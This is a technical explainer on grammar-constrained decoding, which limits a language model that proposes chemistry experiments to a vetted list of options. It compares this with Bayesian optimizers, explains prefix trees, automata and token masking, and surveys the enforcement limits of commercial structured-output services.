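# Grammar-constrained decoding: keeping a language model's experiment proposals inside a vetted list

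## How optimizers and language models choose the next experiment

Grammar-constrained decoding restricts what a language model can write. The model produces text in small pieces, and at each piece the software blocks any continuation that would take the text outside a formally specified set. Developers mostly use it to get well-formed data records from a model. An automated chemistry laboratory could use it to limit a model's proposals to experiments that chemists have already vetted, by permitting only texts that describe those experiments. Older planning algorithms are the natural comparison because they have always chosen from a list fixed in advance.

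### The closed loop

Once chemists have a reaction that works, they usually try to improve it. They change the conditions, run the reaction again and measure the yield (how much of the possible product they obtained) or the selectivity (how much of what formed was the product they wanted). Each experiment specifies the reagents, the solvent, the amount of each, the temperature and the time, and changing any of these makes it a different experiment.

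A self-driving laboratory automates a series of experiments. Software proposes an experiment, robots run it, instruments measure the result, and the software uses that result to make its next proposal. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces this design to Eve, a robot for early-stage drug discovery, and counts a laboratory as self-driving only when the same loop includes both choosing experiments and interpreting results. The component that chooses the next experiment, called the proposer, may be an optimization algorithm or a language model. Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026), in *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*, list robot controllers, sensors and safety interlocks among the other components.

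The contents of a proposal vary between laboratories. In *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues searched for mixtures that produce hydrogen under light. Their "experiment card" lists 25 ingredients. Each of the 13 liquids can have any volume from 0 to 5 mL in steps of 0.25 mL, and each of the 12 powders any mass from 0 to 10 mg in steps of 0.2 mg. The solids in a mixture can total at most 10 mg, and sodium hydroxide and hydrochloric acid cannot be used together. The card has no field for illumination time, which the researchers set themselves, at 60 minutes and later at 15.

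Speed is a large part of a language model's appeal. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a catalysis campaign in which people spent 34.7 person-hours reasoning about 160 experiments, while a language-model agent needed about one hour and ran experiments at twice the rate. The agent saves less time if a chemist has to read every proposal before it runs, and some laboratories already work without this review. Scientific American describes a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks that ran experiments designed by OpenAI's GPT-5 and can operate without constant human oversight.

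### Bayesian optimization

The usual proposer in these laboratories is Bayesian optimization, which chooses experiments with a statistical model of the outcome and a rule that scores every untested candidate. Sin, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Highly parallel optimisation of chemical reactions through automation and machine intelligence*, describe a version that runs up to 96 reactions at a time:

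1. A chemist writes down the plausible options for each field, such as ligands, bases, solvents and temperatures. Software forms all the combinations and deletes the impractical ones, for example those with a temperature above the solvent's boiling point.
2. The software picks a first batch spread widely over the remaining combinations, and the robots run it.
3. A statistical model called a Gaussian process, fitted to the results, gives a predicted outcome and an uncertainty for every combination. Predictions are firmer close to conditions that the laboratory has tested and vaguer far away from them.
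4. An acquisition function turns each prediction and its uncertainty into a score, and the best-scoring combinations form the next batch.
5. The new results join the old ones, and the cycle returns to step 3 until progress stalls or the budget runs out.

The upper confidence bound, a common acquisition function, scores candidate x as μ(x) + κσ(x), where μ is the predicted outcome, σ is the uncertainty and κ is a weight set by the user. A larger κ favors uncertain candidates, which might turn out much better than predicted. Suppose one candidate has a predicted yield of 70 percent with an uncertainty of 3 points, and another has a predicted yield of 60 percent with an uncertainty of 12 points. With κ = 1, the scores are 73 and 72, so the laboratory tries the first candidate. Raising κ to 2 changes the scores to 76 and 84, so the laboratory tries the second candidate instead.

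The candidate list exists before any of this scoring starts. For example, in *Dynamic language model representations for multi-objective reaction optimisation*, Sin, Segura and colleagues (2026) studied a reaction that attaches a cyanide group to a molecule. They chose 40 catalysts, three cyanide sources, five additive options, ten solvents, two co-solvent options and three temperatures. That makes 36,000 combinations, and removing those with a temperature above the solvent's boiling point left 30,000. The optimizer tested 192 of them, under 1 percent. It could choose only from those 30,000, because the acquisition function scored only combinations on the list.

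In that campaign, the best results of the first round all came from the two more toxic cyanide sources. The chemists therefore chose to fix the third, least toxic source for the second round and search again within the smaller set. The system also used a language model to convert descriptions of the 30,000 conditions into numbers for the Gaussian process, but not to write proposals. A language model can lead a planner to propose experiments outside the list only when the model's own text becomes the proposal.

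### How a language model writes a proposal

Möller and colleagues describe two ways of using language models to help choose experiments. In one, the model sets up and supervises a Bayesian optimizer, which still picks most of the experiments. In the other, the model picks the next experiment itself.

*Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (MacKnight, Regio and colleagues, 2025) uses the second arrangement. Its prompt (the text given to the model) lists every field with its valid options, states the goal and how many suggestions to make, and asks the model not to repeat earlier experiments. In each round the model also receives the full history of experiments and results. It then writes an analysis of the trends, a hypothesis, its reasoning and a recommendation. Other prompts leave more choices to the model. In *Beyond Accuracy*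 (2026), a benchmark of experiment planning, the model has to propose hypotheses about how a reaction proceeds, then choose starting concentrations of substrate, catalyst and product to tell them apart.

Whatever the prompt, the model produces its answer one token at a time. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the software converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, draws a token and appends it to the text, and the model computes new scores for the longer text. The probability of a whole proposal y, made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, is therefore a product:

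P(y | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | prompt, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favors the highest-scoring token. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability at temperature T is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. In an invented example, the model has reached the solvent field and, at T = 1, gives 70 percent to tetrahydrofuran, 25 percent to dioxane and 5 percent to dimethyl sulfoxide (DMSO), with each name treated as a single token. At T = 0.7, the shares become about 80, 18 and 1.8 percent. Even then, the chance of drawing DMSO at least once in 100 independent draws is about 84 percent.

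MacKnight and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for most of the models that allowed the setting. The experiments in *Beyond Accuracy* ran at temperature 0, also called greedy decoding, where the software always takes the most probable token. This removes the deliberate randomness, but the proposal can still differ between runs if a new result in the history or a changed sentence in the prompt alters which token is most probable.

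Yeow and colleagues measured how much random sampling inside the model changes its proposals. They restarted their campaign 20 times with GPT-5.1, using the same experiment card, attached files and batch size of 16, so that only the sampling varied. The 20 opening batches differed but overlapped heavily. The combination of ingredients that did best in the first phase of the real campaign appeared in 2 of the 320 proposals, both from the same restart. When they restarted from a point where the model had 23 batches of results to read, the same combination appeared in 194 of 320.

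The text supplied to the model also had a large effect. With ten background files attached, 14 of 20 restarts proposed the soap-like additive sodium dodecyl sulfate at least once in the opening batch, compared with 4 of 20 without the files. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning can also affect the output, because every probability in the product above depends on the exact text before it. A different early token then changes the probabilities of all the later ones. The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) mentions a laboratory agent system that was sensitive to prompt formatting in this way and also strayed from its instructions. Oh, Fang and colleagues, in *Synergizing Chemical and AI Communities for Advancing Laboratories of the Future*, conclude from the randomness alone that language models' outputs need careful validation.

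Listing the valid options in the prompt makes a language model more likely to choose them, often much more likely, but other options still have a nonzero probability. MacKnight and colleagues also used function calling, in which the model fills in the fields of a predefined request, to restrict it to the listed values. They report that this restriction "does not always hold". Their experiments were lookups in tables of published results, so an invalid suggestion used up one unit of budget and did no other harm. On a robot, the same suggestion would go to the dispensing arm unless another component rejected it.

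### Safe, enumerated and reachable sets

Sodium hydride, a strong base, and DMSO, a solvent, are ordinary laboratory chemicals that can decompose when mixed, giving off heat and gas. The heat speeds up the decomposition, and in a closed vessel the pressure can build until the vessel bursts. Sin and colleagues give this pair as an example of the unsafe combinations that their 2025 software filters out before the search begins. A chemist who sees the pair in a proposed recipe has a chance to stop, but a liquid-handling robot dispenses the specified volumes, seals the plate and heats it, perhaps at night with nobody in the room. A few milligrams in a small well may only spoil a plate, while a larger heated reactor could injure someone.

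So a safety judgment has to cover a complete experiment, with its reagents, amounts and conditions together, on a particular apparatus. The **safe set** contains the complete experiments that qualified people have judged acceptable to run on that apparatus, though their judgment can be wrong.

An **enumerated set** is a finite set that someone has written down, either by listing every member or by listing the options for each field. Listing the options is often the only practical way. For example, the fields on Yeow and colleagues' card allow about 5 × 10³⁷ combinations before the rules on totals and exclusions remove most of them, and nobody could review that many one by one. An enumerated set can still contain dangerous combinations. If the fields offer sodium hydride as a base and DMSO as a solvent, the set includes that dangerous pair unless another rule excludes it.

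A proposer's **reachable set** contains every experiment, however unlikely, that the proposer could output under any prompt, history or random seed (the number that starts a computer's random draws). GPT-5.1's reachable set includes the combination that appeared in 2 of Yeow and colleagues' 320 proposals, as well as experiments that no test run has ever produced. Repeated trials can therefore show that an experiment is reachable, but not that it is unreachable.

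When a Bayesian optimizer chooses from a finite list, people can know its reachable set without running anything, because every possible output is a row of the list. If qualified people have vetted every row, every output is also in the safe set. A language model that writes freely is not limited to a list. The formula that turns its scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the software discards the least likely tokens, the model could in principle write almost any text, including the name of a reagent that nobody considered. Grammar-constrained decoding sets the probability of blocked tokens to exactly zero. Does that give the language model the same known reachable set as the optimizer?

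Restricting a model to a vetted list may change which of the permitted experiments it picks, and it rules out good experiments that nobody put on the list. In OpenAI's *AI chemist improves reaction*, GPT-5.4 started from the open-ended goal of improving Chan–Lam coupling, a copper-catalyzed reaction. It singled out a difficult class of starting materials called primary sulfonamides and suggested adding mild oxidants, including a compound called TEMPO. After two rounds of experiments, the mean yield had risen from 16.6 to 25.2 percent. MacKnight and colleagues used a dataset on the same reaction and the same class of starting materials. Its candidate list contains 1,920 combinations of sulfonamide, boronic acid, copper catalyst, solvent and base. The list has no field for an added oxidant, so a model confined to it could not have suggested TEMPO.

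## How a grammar limits what a model can write

Grammar-constrained decoding leaves the language model unchanged and adds a second program, the checker. The checker runs after the model has scored its tokens and before the software draws one. It reads the text so far and works out which tokens the grammar allows next.

### One decoding step

Let L be the set of permitted texts. It might contain the names on a reagent list, or every experiment record that has an approved value in each field. In the theory of formal languages any set of texts is a language, and a grammar is a finite set of rules that defines one. When the model has written the text x, the next token comes about as follows:

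1. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, whether or not L permits it.
2. The checker finds the tokens that keep the text completable. A token passes if at least one continuation after it would end in a permitted text.
3. The software changes the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity.
4. The software converts the scores into probabilities. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the blocked tokens get a probability of exactly zero, and the software rescales the rest to sum to one.
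5. The software draws a token and appends it to the text, and the checker updates its place in the grammar.

Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, write the set of allowed tokens from step 2 as

A(x) = {v : there is a text y such that xvy is in L}

where xvy means x followed by the token v and then by y. The token that ends the text has its own rule: the checker allows it only if x is already a complete member of L. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, give the formula for the masked probabilities. With the temperature T included, and z_v for the score of token v, it reads

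q(v | x) = exp(z_v/T) / Σ exp(z_w/T) if v is in A(x), and q(v | x) = 0 otherwise

where the sum runs over the tokens w in A(x) only.

In the earlier solvent example, the model gives 70 percent to tetrahydrofuran, 25 percent to dioxane and 5 percent to DMSO. If the approved list leaves out DMSO, the software divides the other two shares by 0.95, which gives about 74 and 26 percent, and the model can never write DMSO. The ratio between the two permitted solvents stays the same here, but masking can change it when names are several tokens long.

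### A prefix tree for four reagents

For a list of names, the checker can be a prefix tree, or trie. The tree starts from an empty root, each branch adds one token, and names that begin alike share a path until they differ. Suppose the list contains sodium acetate, sodium acetate trihydrate, sodium carbonate and calcium hydride, and that each word is a single token. The tree then allows the following:

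| Text so far | Allowed next tokens |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | sodium, calcium |
| sodium | acetate, carbonate |
| sodium acetate | trihydrate, end of text |
| sodium acetate trihydrate | end of text |
| sodium carbonate | end of text |
| calcium | hydride |
| calcium hydride | end of text |

Suppose the model has written "sodium" and assigns a probability of 60 percent to "hydride" as the next word, 9 percent to "carbonate", 3 percent to "acetate" and the rest to other words. Without the grammar, it would most likely name sodium hydride, the base that can decompose violently in DMSO. The tree allows only "carbonate" and "acetate" after "sodium", so the software rescales their probabilities to 75 and 25 percent and chooses between them.

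A simpler filter would keep one list of allowed tokens for each position. In this example, it would allow sodium or calcium in first place and acetate, carbonate or hydride in second. Sodium hydride would get through because each word is allowed in its position. In *FlashTrie*, Anandakumar, Mukkara and colleagues (2026) tested a filter of this kind against a real prefix tree and pointed out that the two enforce different constraints. The filter was also slower, averaging 11.3 milliseconds per request against the tree's 1.9 with 1,000 partial texts under consideration at once.

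Their work belongs to generative retrieval, in which a model answers a search query by writing the identifier of a document or product. Only identifiers that exist are useful, so researchers have built prefix trees far larger than any reagent list. *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (2020) stored about 6 million Wikipedia titles in a tree of about 600 MB. Anandakumar and colleagues stored 800 million keyword sequences in about 3 GB and built the tree in 13 minutes. At YouTube, Su, Katsman and colleagues limited a recommendation model to 20 million videos uploaded in the previous seven days (*Vectorizing the Trie*, 2026). Their check added 0.033 milliseconds per token, or 0.25 percent of the model's running time, and every recommendation met the constraint.

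Su and colleagues also measured a shortcut that stores a compressed fingerprint of each valid beginning instead of the tree. Because different texts can share a fingerprint, the shortcut wrongly accepted 2.1 percent of invalid candidates. A video platform could tolerate showing an occasional old video, but a laboratory that relies on the mask for safety could not use this method.

If someone can list complete experiments, a prefix tree can hold them as easily as names. The 30,000 reaction conditions in Sin, Segura and colleagues' cyanation campaign would make a tiny tree by these standards. The card that Yeow and colleagues used allows far too many combinations to list. *GenIE* (2021) faced the same problem with statements made of an entity, a relation and another entity, which had too many possible combinations to store. It used one tree for entities and another for relations, and the position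 in the statement determined which tree applied. An experiment record can likewise use a separate tree for each field, but the trees then permit every combination of the listed options.

### Automata for patterns and stacks for nesting

A prefix tree is a special case of a finite automaton. An automaton has a finite number of states, including a start state, and rules that determine the next state from the current state and the next character. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a text if it is in one of them after reading the whole text from the start state.

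Automata can be much smaller than trees because different paths can lead to the same state. For example, the liquid volumes on Yeow and colleagues' card take 21 values, from 0.00 to 5.00 mL in steps of 0.25 mL. A character-by-character prefix tree for these values has 55 nodes. An automaton needs only eight states because prefixes that can be followed by the same endings, such as "3." and "4.", can share a state. Paths can also form loops, so a finite automaton can describe an unlimited set, such as all whole numbers. Programmers usually write the pattern as a regular expression, a compact notation that software converts into an automaton.

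What an automaton knows about the text so far is only which state it is in. With a fixed number of states, it cannot keep track of brackets nested to any depth. This matters for JSON, a common format for data records, because its records and lists can contain further records and lists. Consider a small grammar for nested lists:

- list → [ items ]
- items → item, or item , items
- item → name, or list

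Each rule gives the ways to replace the symbol on its left, and a text belongs to the language if the rules can produce it starting from "list". Such grammars are called context-free. Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) explain in *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* that these grammars can describe everything finite automata can, and also recursive structures.

An engine checks text against such a grammar with a pushdown automaton, a finite automaton with a stack for memory. The automaton adds an entry to the stack at every opening bracket and removes one at every closing bracket. After the text "[THF, [dioxane", the stack has two entries. Unless the name continues, the next character must be a comma or a closing bracket. After two closing brackets, the stack is empty and the engine allows only the end of the text.

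Practical engines often divide this work between two programs. A lexer groups characters into units called terminals, such as numbers, quoted strings and brackets, and a parser checks their order. An experiment record with a fixed set of fields has a fixed depth, so a finite automaton could check it in principle. A general parser is more convenient because the same engine can handle any JSON format a laboratory chooses.

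### Tokens that do not match the grammar

So far each reagent word has been one token, but this is rare in real vocabularies. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, builds its vocabulary from character sequences that are frequent in its training text. Chemical names are rare in general text, so they tend to break into fragments. To reduce this fragmentation, *ChEmbed* (2025), a project on searching the chemical literature, trained a tokenizer on more than 2 million systematic names and then added 900 chemistry tokens to a general-purpose vocabulary.

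Suppose a general tokenizer splits tetrahydrofuran into "tet", "rah", "ydro", "fur" and "an". In a JSON record, a closing quotation mark and a comma follow the name, and the vocabulary may contain a token that combines "an" with both. This single token finishes the name, closes the string and starts the next part of the record. The mismatch between the model's tokens and the grammar's units is called token misalignment.

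*Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) gives an example with two terminals. B is an "a" followed by one or more b's, and C is an "a" followed by one or more c's. The grammar requires B and C to alternate, starting with B. Suppose the model produces the token "aba". The first two letters complete a B, and the last letter starts another terminal, which could become either a B or a C. The checker has to allow the token, because a C can follow, and then block "b" at the next step. To support these checks, Park and colleagues' engine builds a table before generation starts. The table lists the sequences of terminals that could result from each combination of lexer state and vocabulary token.

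Different token sequences can also produce the same text. If the vocabulary contains "f", "oo" and "foo", the model can write "foo" as one token or two. A filter that blocks only one token sequence for "DMSO" would therefore miss "DMSO" spelled with other tokens. Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, solve this by building a second automaton that converts each token into its characters and combining it with the automaton for the pattern. The combined automaton accepts every token sequence that spells a permitted text and no others.

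Poor handling of misalignment usually makes the model's answers worse. In *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024) had the model Mistral 7B answer school mathematics problems in JSON. Without constraints, it got 41.5 percent right. A simple checker that blocked tokens spanning two terminals reduced this to 30.8 percent, because it forced the model into token sequences it would rarely have produced. With a checker that allowed such tokens, the model got 41.8 percent right. The simple checker's outputs were still valid JSON, so a laboratory that checked only validity would not notice the drop in accuracy.

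### Why every finished output is permitted

The guarantee follows from the definition of A(x). A text is viable if it is in L or can be continued to form a text in L.

- The empty text is viable, provided L has at least one member.
- If x is viable and the software appends a token from A(x), the longer text is viable too, because that is the condition for membership in A(x).
- The software can end the text only when the text is in L.

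So every text that ends is in L. Alpay and Senturk prove the result in this way. The proof does not use the prompt, the history of experiments or the model's weights, because these can only affect the scores, and even a high score cannot unblock a token that the checker has blocked. The temperature makes no difference either, since the formula gives blocked tokens zero probability at every T above 0, and greedy decoding takes the highest-scoring allowed token. If an attached file contained an instruction to use sodium hydride, or if someone replaced the model's weights with random numbers, the output would still be one of the permitted texts, though possibly a foolish one.

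The model also cannot get stuck partway through a text, as long as its vocabulary can spell a continuation that the grammar allows. A viable text that is complete may end, and one that is incomplete always has such a continuation. Koo and colleagues give an example where the vocabulary falls short: the grammar describes hexadecimal numbers, which use the letters A to F, but the vocabulary contains only digits. A vocabulary that includes every individual character as a token avoids the problem.

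Alpay and Senturk also show that the set A(x) depends only on which texts are in L, not on how the rules describe them. Engineers can therefore replace a slow grammar with a faster one without changing the mask at any step, as long as both grammars define the same language.

An unmasked model gives every token some probability, but many systems discard the unlikely ones. Top-k truncation keeps the k highest-scoring tokens, and top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of highest-scoring tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the solvent example, top-p truncation with p = 0.9 keeps tetrahydrofuran and dioxane, which together have 95 percent of the probability, and discards DMSO.

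Top-k or top-p truncation removes options, as a mask does, but which ones it removes depends on the model's own scores. If a line added to the prompt reported that the starting material dissolves only in DMSO, DMSO's probability might rise to 60 percent, and a truncation that had removed it would then keep it. The reachable set includes everything the model could write under any prompt and history, so it can't be determined from the value of k or p.

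Truncation can also interfere with a real mask if the software applies it first, because discarding the low-scoring tokens may leave no permitted token to draw. Su and colleagues found that permitted items often lay outside the 50 highest-scoring tokens, even with a vocabulary of just 2,048.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that the checker computes A(x) correctly, but real engines have bugs. Park and colleagues found that one engine, SynCode, blocked tokens it should have allowed. Another, XGrammar, failed to compile, looped endlessly or crashed on each of the three programming-language grammars in their tests. For a laboratory, losing some good experiments or having the engine stop working is better than letting an unvetted experiment through, which can happen when an engine blocks too little.

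Newer tests are more encouraging. Li and colleagues tested several engines on 1,000 JSON formats, using 1,337 records that should be accepted and 2,072 that should be rejected. XGrammar, by then using a different parsing method, handled every record correctly. LLGuidance, another open-source engine, reached 99.9 percent, and Li and colleagues' own method reached 99.6 percent. They traced all of their method's errors to the lexer, which rejected valid text. A perfect score on a few thousand records is good evidence, but the proof holds only if the checker is always right.

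The grammar also has to define the set its writer intended. In most versions of regular expressions, an unescaped period matches any character, so the pattern 5.00, meant as a volume in milliliters, also permits 5000. Li and colleagues found errors of the opposite kind in a published grammar for SQL, a database language, which could not handle the word NOT in conditions. They also used 100 tasks, each with its own JSON format. For five of them, their conversion program could not produce a suitable grammar, so they enforced only the general rules of JSON. The model's output in those five tasks was sure to be JSON, but it could have had the wrong fields or values. A laboratory system that did the same would allow any name in the reagent field.

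The third condition is that the output finishes. If generation stops at a length limit, the result is only the beginning of a permitted text. This is usually easy to detect, because a JSON record without its closing brace is not valid JSON. It may be harder to detect in a bare list of names. For example, "sodium acetate trihydrate" cut off after two words becomes "sodium acetate", which is also on the list but has a different mass per mole.

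All of this applies to models that write from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in the tokens of a text in any order, so a partial text can have gaps in several places, and checking only its beginning is not enough. Mündler and colleagues developed a method that rejects a proposed insertion if the remaining gaps could no longer be filled to give a permitted text. They tried it on computer code, JSON and descriptions of molecules. With this check, generation took less than twice as long on average.

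### Speed

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, Qwen2.5 about 151,000 and Gemma 3 about 262,000. An engine that runs the parser separately on every token at every step can take longer than the model itself. Most of the engineering effort has gone into avoiding this delay.

XGrammar sorts the tokens in advance for each position in the grammar. Many tokens are always allowed or always blocked at a given position, and the rest depend on what is in the stack. In the grammar for nested lists, for example, a token made of two closing brackets is valid only if at least two brackets are open. XGrammar has to test such tokens while the model is writing. Parser stack classification, the method of Li and colleagues, does this work in advance too. They proved that a finite automaton can recognize exactly those stacks that permit a given token. Their program builds these automata for the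 whole vocabulary and merges them into one. During generation, a single pass over the stack then gives a precomputed mask.

Their measurements with the Llama 3 vocabulary show how much the engines differ:

| Engine | Microseconds per token, JSON formats | Microseconds per token, Java |
|---|---|---|
| Parser stack classification | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| LLGuidance | 73 | 1,352 |
| GreatGramma (Park and colleagues) | 8,556 | 21,403 |
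| XGrammar | 26,258 | 309,514 |

The preparation took about half a minute for a JSON format, or nearly a minute with Gemma's larger vocabulary. For SQL, it took more than an hour and about 255 GB of memory with two of the three vocabularies.

XGrammar's developers report very different numbers. In *XGrammar-2*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), a separate group despite the names, measured 126 microseconds per token on a large collection of JSON formats, about 200 times faster than the figure in the table. Their new version needs around 10 milliseconds to prepare a grammar for a typical set of software tools, compared with more than a second for the old one. In complete runs, it stayed within 6 percent of the speed of unconstrained generation. The same paper reports 250 microseconds per token for LLGuidance in one format and over 1,000 in another, while LLGuidance's documentation gives about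 50. The versions, computers and grammars differed between these tests, and each group's own engine came out well, so the rankings deserve little weight. LLGuidance is still fast enough for heavy commercial use, since its developers report in *llg go brrr* that OpenAI had adopted it for structured outputs by May 2025.

Prefix trees take even less computation. *GRAFT* (2026), a system for searching scientific papers, describes the tree lookups as negligible compared with the model's own computation. The constraint doesn't reduce the model's computation, because the model still scores all 128,256 tokens at every step, including those the mask then removes.

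Grammar checks take little time compared with a laboratory experiment. For a 300-token proposal, they add about eight seconds at the slowest JSON figure in the table and about 0.02 seconds at LLGuidance's figure. Yeow and colleagues illuminated their mixtures for 15 to 60 minutes. A laboratory can therefore choose its engine for correctness rather than speed, and it has time to run a second, independent checker on the finished text.

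## What commercial structured-output services enforce

Many laboratories will rent a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google instead of installing a grammar engine themselves. They will use structured outputs, a feature that makes the model's reply conform to a format the user specifies in the request. The user writes this format in JSON Schema, a standard for defining which fields and values a structured record may contain. The company's software converts the schema into a grammar and applies it while the model writes. Each company supports only part of the standard, so the same schema can restrict the model's output fully on one service but only partly on another.

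A schema for a reaction proposal could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "base": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["sodium carbonate", "sodium acetate", "triethylamine"]
    },
    "solvent": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["tetrahydrofuran", "dioxane", "ethanol"]
    },
    "temperature_c": {
      "type": "integer",
      "minimum": 20,
      "maximum": 80
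    }
  },
  "required": ["base", "solvent", "temperature_c"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The keyword `enum` limits a field to listed values, while `minimum` and `maximum` set the range of a number. The last two lines make all three fields compulsory and rule out any other fields. There are 61 whole numbers from 20 to 80, so the schema permits 3 × 3 × 61 = 549 proposals. It would take a further rule to exclude some of these, such as those that heat tetrahydrofuran above its boiling point of 66 °C.

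### Prompted schemas, JSON mode and strict mode

A schema pasted into the prompt is an instruction that the model may not follow. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, gave a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, a schema and two worked examples without constraining its output. The output matched the schema for 90 percent of a set of simple function descriptions, but only 13 percent of a set of large schemas from GitHub.

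JSON mode makes the reply valid JSON but does not check it against a schema, so a record that proposes sodium hydride in DMSO at 150 °C would pass. OpenAI still offers this mode for older models and recommends structured outputs wherever they are available. Google Cloud's *Structured output* describes a weaker guarantee on Google's enterprise platform. If the developer asks for JSON without supplying a schema, it calls the request a "strong hint" and mentions a small risk of malformed JSON.

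Only strict enforcement blocks tokens that would violate the schema, and developers often have to turn it on, for example by adding `"strict": true` to the request. Function calling also works without it, so this step is easy to overlook. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* advises developers with many functions to reserve strict mode for the critical ones and rely on the model's "natural adherence" for the rest. The invalid suggestions that MacKnight and colleagues saw despite function calling are therefore not, by themselves, evidence that strict enforcement fails.

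A service can also show the model the schema it enforces, which doesn't change the proposals the decoder permits. Anthropic automatically adds a description of the format to the prompt. The documentation for vLLM, an open-source program for running models on one's own computers, recommends adding the schema to the prompt by hand. Google Cloud, however, warns that repeating the schema in the prompt can lower the quality of the output.

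### The temperature limit on each service

In late 2026, the services treated the example's temperature limit differently:

| Service | `minimum` and `maximum` | If the schema contains an unsupported keyword |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Supported, except on fine-tuned models | The request fails |
| Claude API | Not supported | The request fails, unless a helper library rewrites the schema first |
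| Gemini API | Supported | Not specified |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Supported | The service ignores the keyword |
| vLLM | Depends on the engine | Depends on the engine |

The example works as written on OpenAI's standard models, but not on fine-tuned models, which a customer has trained further on its own data. A laboratory that fine-tuned a model on its reaction records could not use `minimum` and `maximum` with it. OpenAI returns an error for unsupported schemas in strict mode, so the laboratory should discover the problem before any proposal reaches a robot.

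Anthropic's service also returns an error if it receives `minimum` or `maximum`. However, many developers send their requests through Anthropic's helper libraries, and most of these change the schema first. They delete the two limits and restate them in the field's description, which the model can read. The temperature field then looks roughly like this:

```json
"temperature_c": {
  "type": "integer",
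  "description": "{minimum: 20, maximum: 80}"
}
```

The decoder now permits any whole number, so the model could write 150, though it will probably follow the description. Some helpers would catch this because they check the finished reply against the original schema. These include the recommended Python method and the TypeScript helper for schemas written with the Zod library. The TypeScript helper for plain JSON schemas does not check the reply, and the Java helper rejects the schema instead of changing it. A developer who tried only sensible prompts might never notice that the decoder doesn't enforce the limits, because the replies would all stay between 20 and 80.

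Google supports both limits on its two platforms, but *Structured outputs*, its guide to the Gemini API, still tells developers to validate values in their own application. The enterprise platform has a more serious gap, because it ignores unsupported keywords without returning an error. One of these is `pattern`, which requires text to match a regular expression. If a laboratory used `pattern` to restrict volumes, the platform would accept the schema and return normal-looking records with unrestricted volumes. The company .txt, which sells a grammar engine, instead rejects any request with an unsupported keyword and identifies the problem in the error message, according to its *Supported JSON Schema Features*.

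With vLLM, enforcement depends on which engine handles the request. vLLM's *Structured Outputs* lists XGrammar and Guidance, which is built on LLGuidance, as the available engines. By default, vLLM chooses between them based on the request. In a checklist from late 2024, Geng and colleagues recorded that both engines could enforce limits on whole numbers but only LLGuidance could enforce them on decimals. *GRID* (2026), which introduces another engine, reports that XGrammar ignores constraints on values by default. A laboratory should therefore select the engine explicitly and test whether its installed version enforces the numeric limits it needs. It should also check that enforcement is on, because turning on reasoning with Qwen3 Coder models can disable structured outputs unless the operator sets an extra option.

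These details change quickly. The 2024 checklist shows no support for numeric limits at OpenAI or Google, but both have since added it. Google announced its change in *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*.

### Listing the allowed temperatures

The repair is to replace the range with a list:

```json
"temperature_c": {
  "type": "string",
  "enum": ["25", "40", "60", "80"]
}
```

The schema now permits 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 proposals, and strict mode enforces the list of temperatures on every service in the table. The temperatures are in quotation marks, which makes them strings, so the laboratory's software converts them back to numbers. Anthropic and the Gemini API also accept numbers in an enum, but Google Cloud accepts only strings. A laboratory that wants every whole degree can list all 61 values, which gives the same choices as the original range.

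Anthropic's enums have one documented weakness, which is that the model may return a listed value with different capitalization without the service reporting an error. Anthropic recommends ignoring capitalization when comparing values and avoiding lists in which two values differ only in capitalization. Capitalization errors don't affect temperatures, and "sodium Carbonate" is still recognizable, but they can turn Co (cobalt) into CO (carbon monoxide), so full names are safer than chemical symbols.

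The length of the list can also be a problem. Some user reports give OpenAI's limit as 500 enum values per schema, but the current documentation sets these limits:

- A schema can have up to 1,000 enum values across all its fields.
- If one field has more than 250 text values, their total length cannot exceed 15,000 characters.
- All field names, definition names and listed values together cannot exceed 120,000 characters.

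A schema that lists the options for each field usually stays within the limit on the number of values. Sin, Segura and colleagues' cyanation campaign has only 63 options. Yeow and colleagues' experiment card would need 885 values, with 21 volumes for each of 13 liquids and 51 masses for each of 12 powders. That is within the current limit but above the earlier one of 500.

Complete experiments are harder to list. A single enum can hold at most 1,000 of them, and at that size the entries can average only 15 characters. A code such as "exp-0417" would fit but a recipe would not, so the prompt would have to explain each code. The 30,000 reaction conditions from the cyanation campaign are far too many for OpenAI's service, even as codes. A laboratory running its own engine could store them in a prefix tree.

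Anthropic and Google publish no maximum number of enum values. Anthropic allows up to 24 optional fields and 16 fields with alternative types per request. It also rejects schemas whose compiled grammar is too large or takes more than 180 seconds to prepare. Google Cloud lists enums with many values among the possible causes of an error. In these cases the request fails, so no unlisted value gets through.

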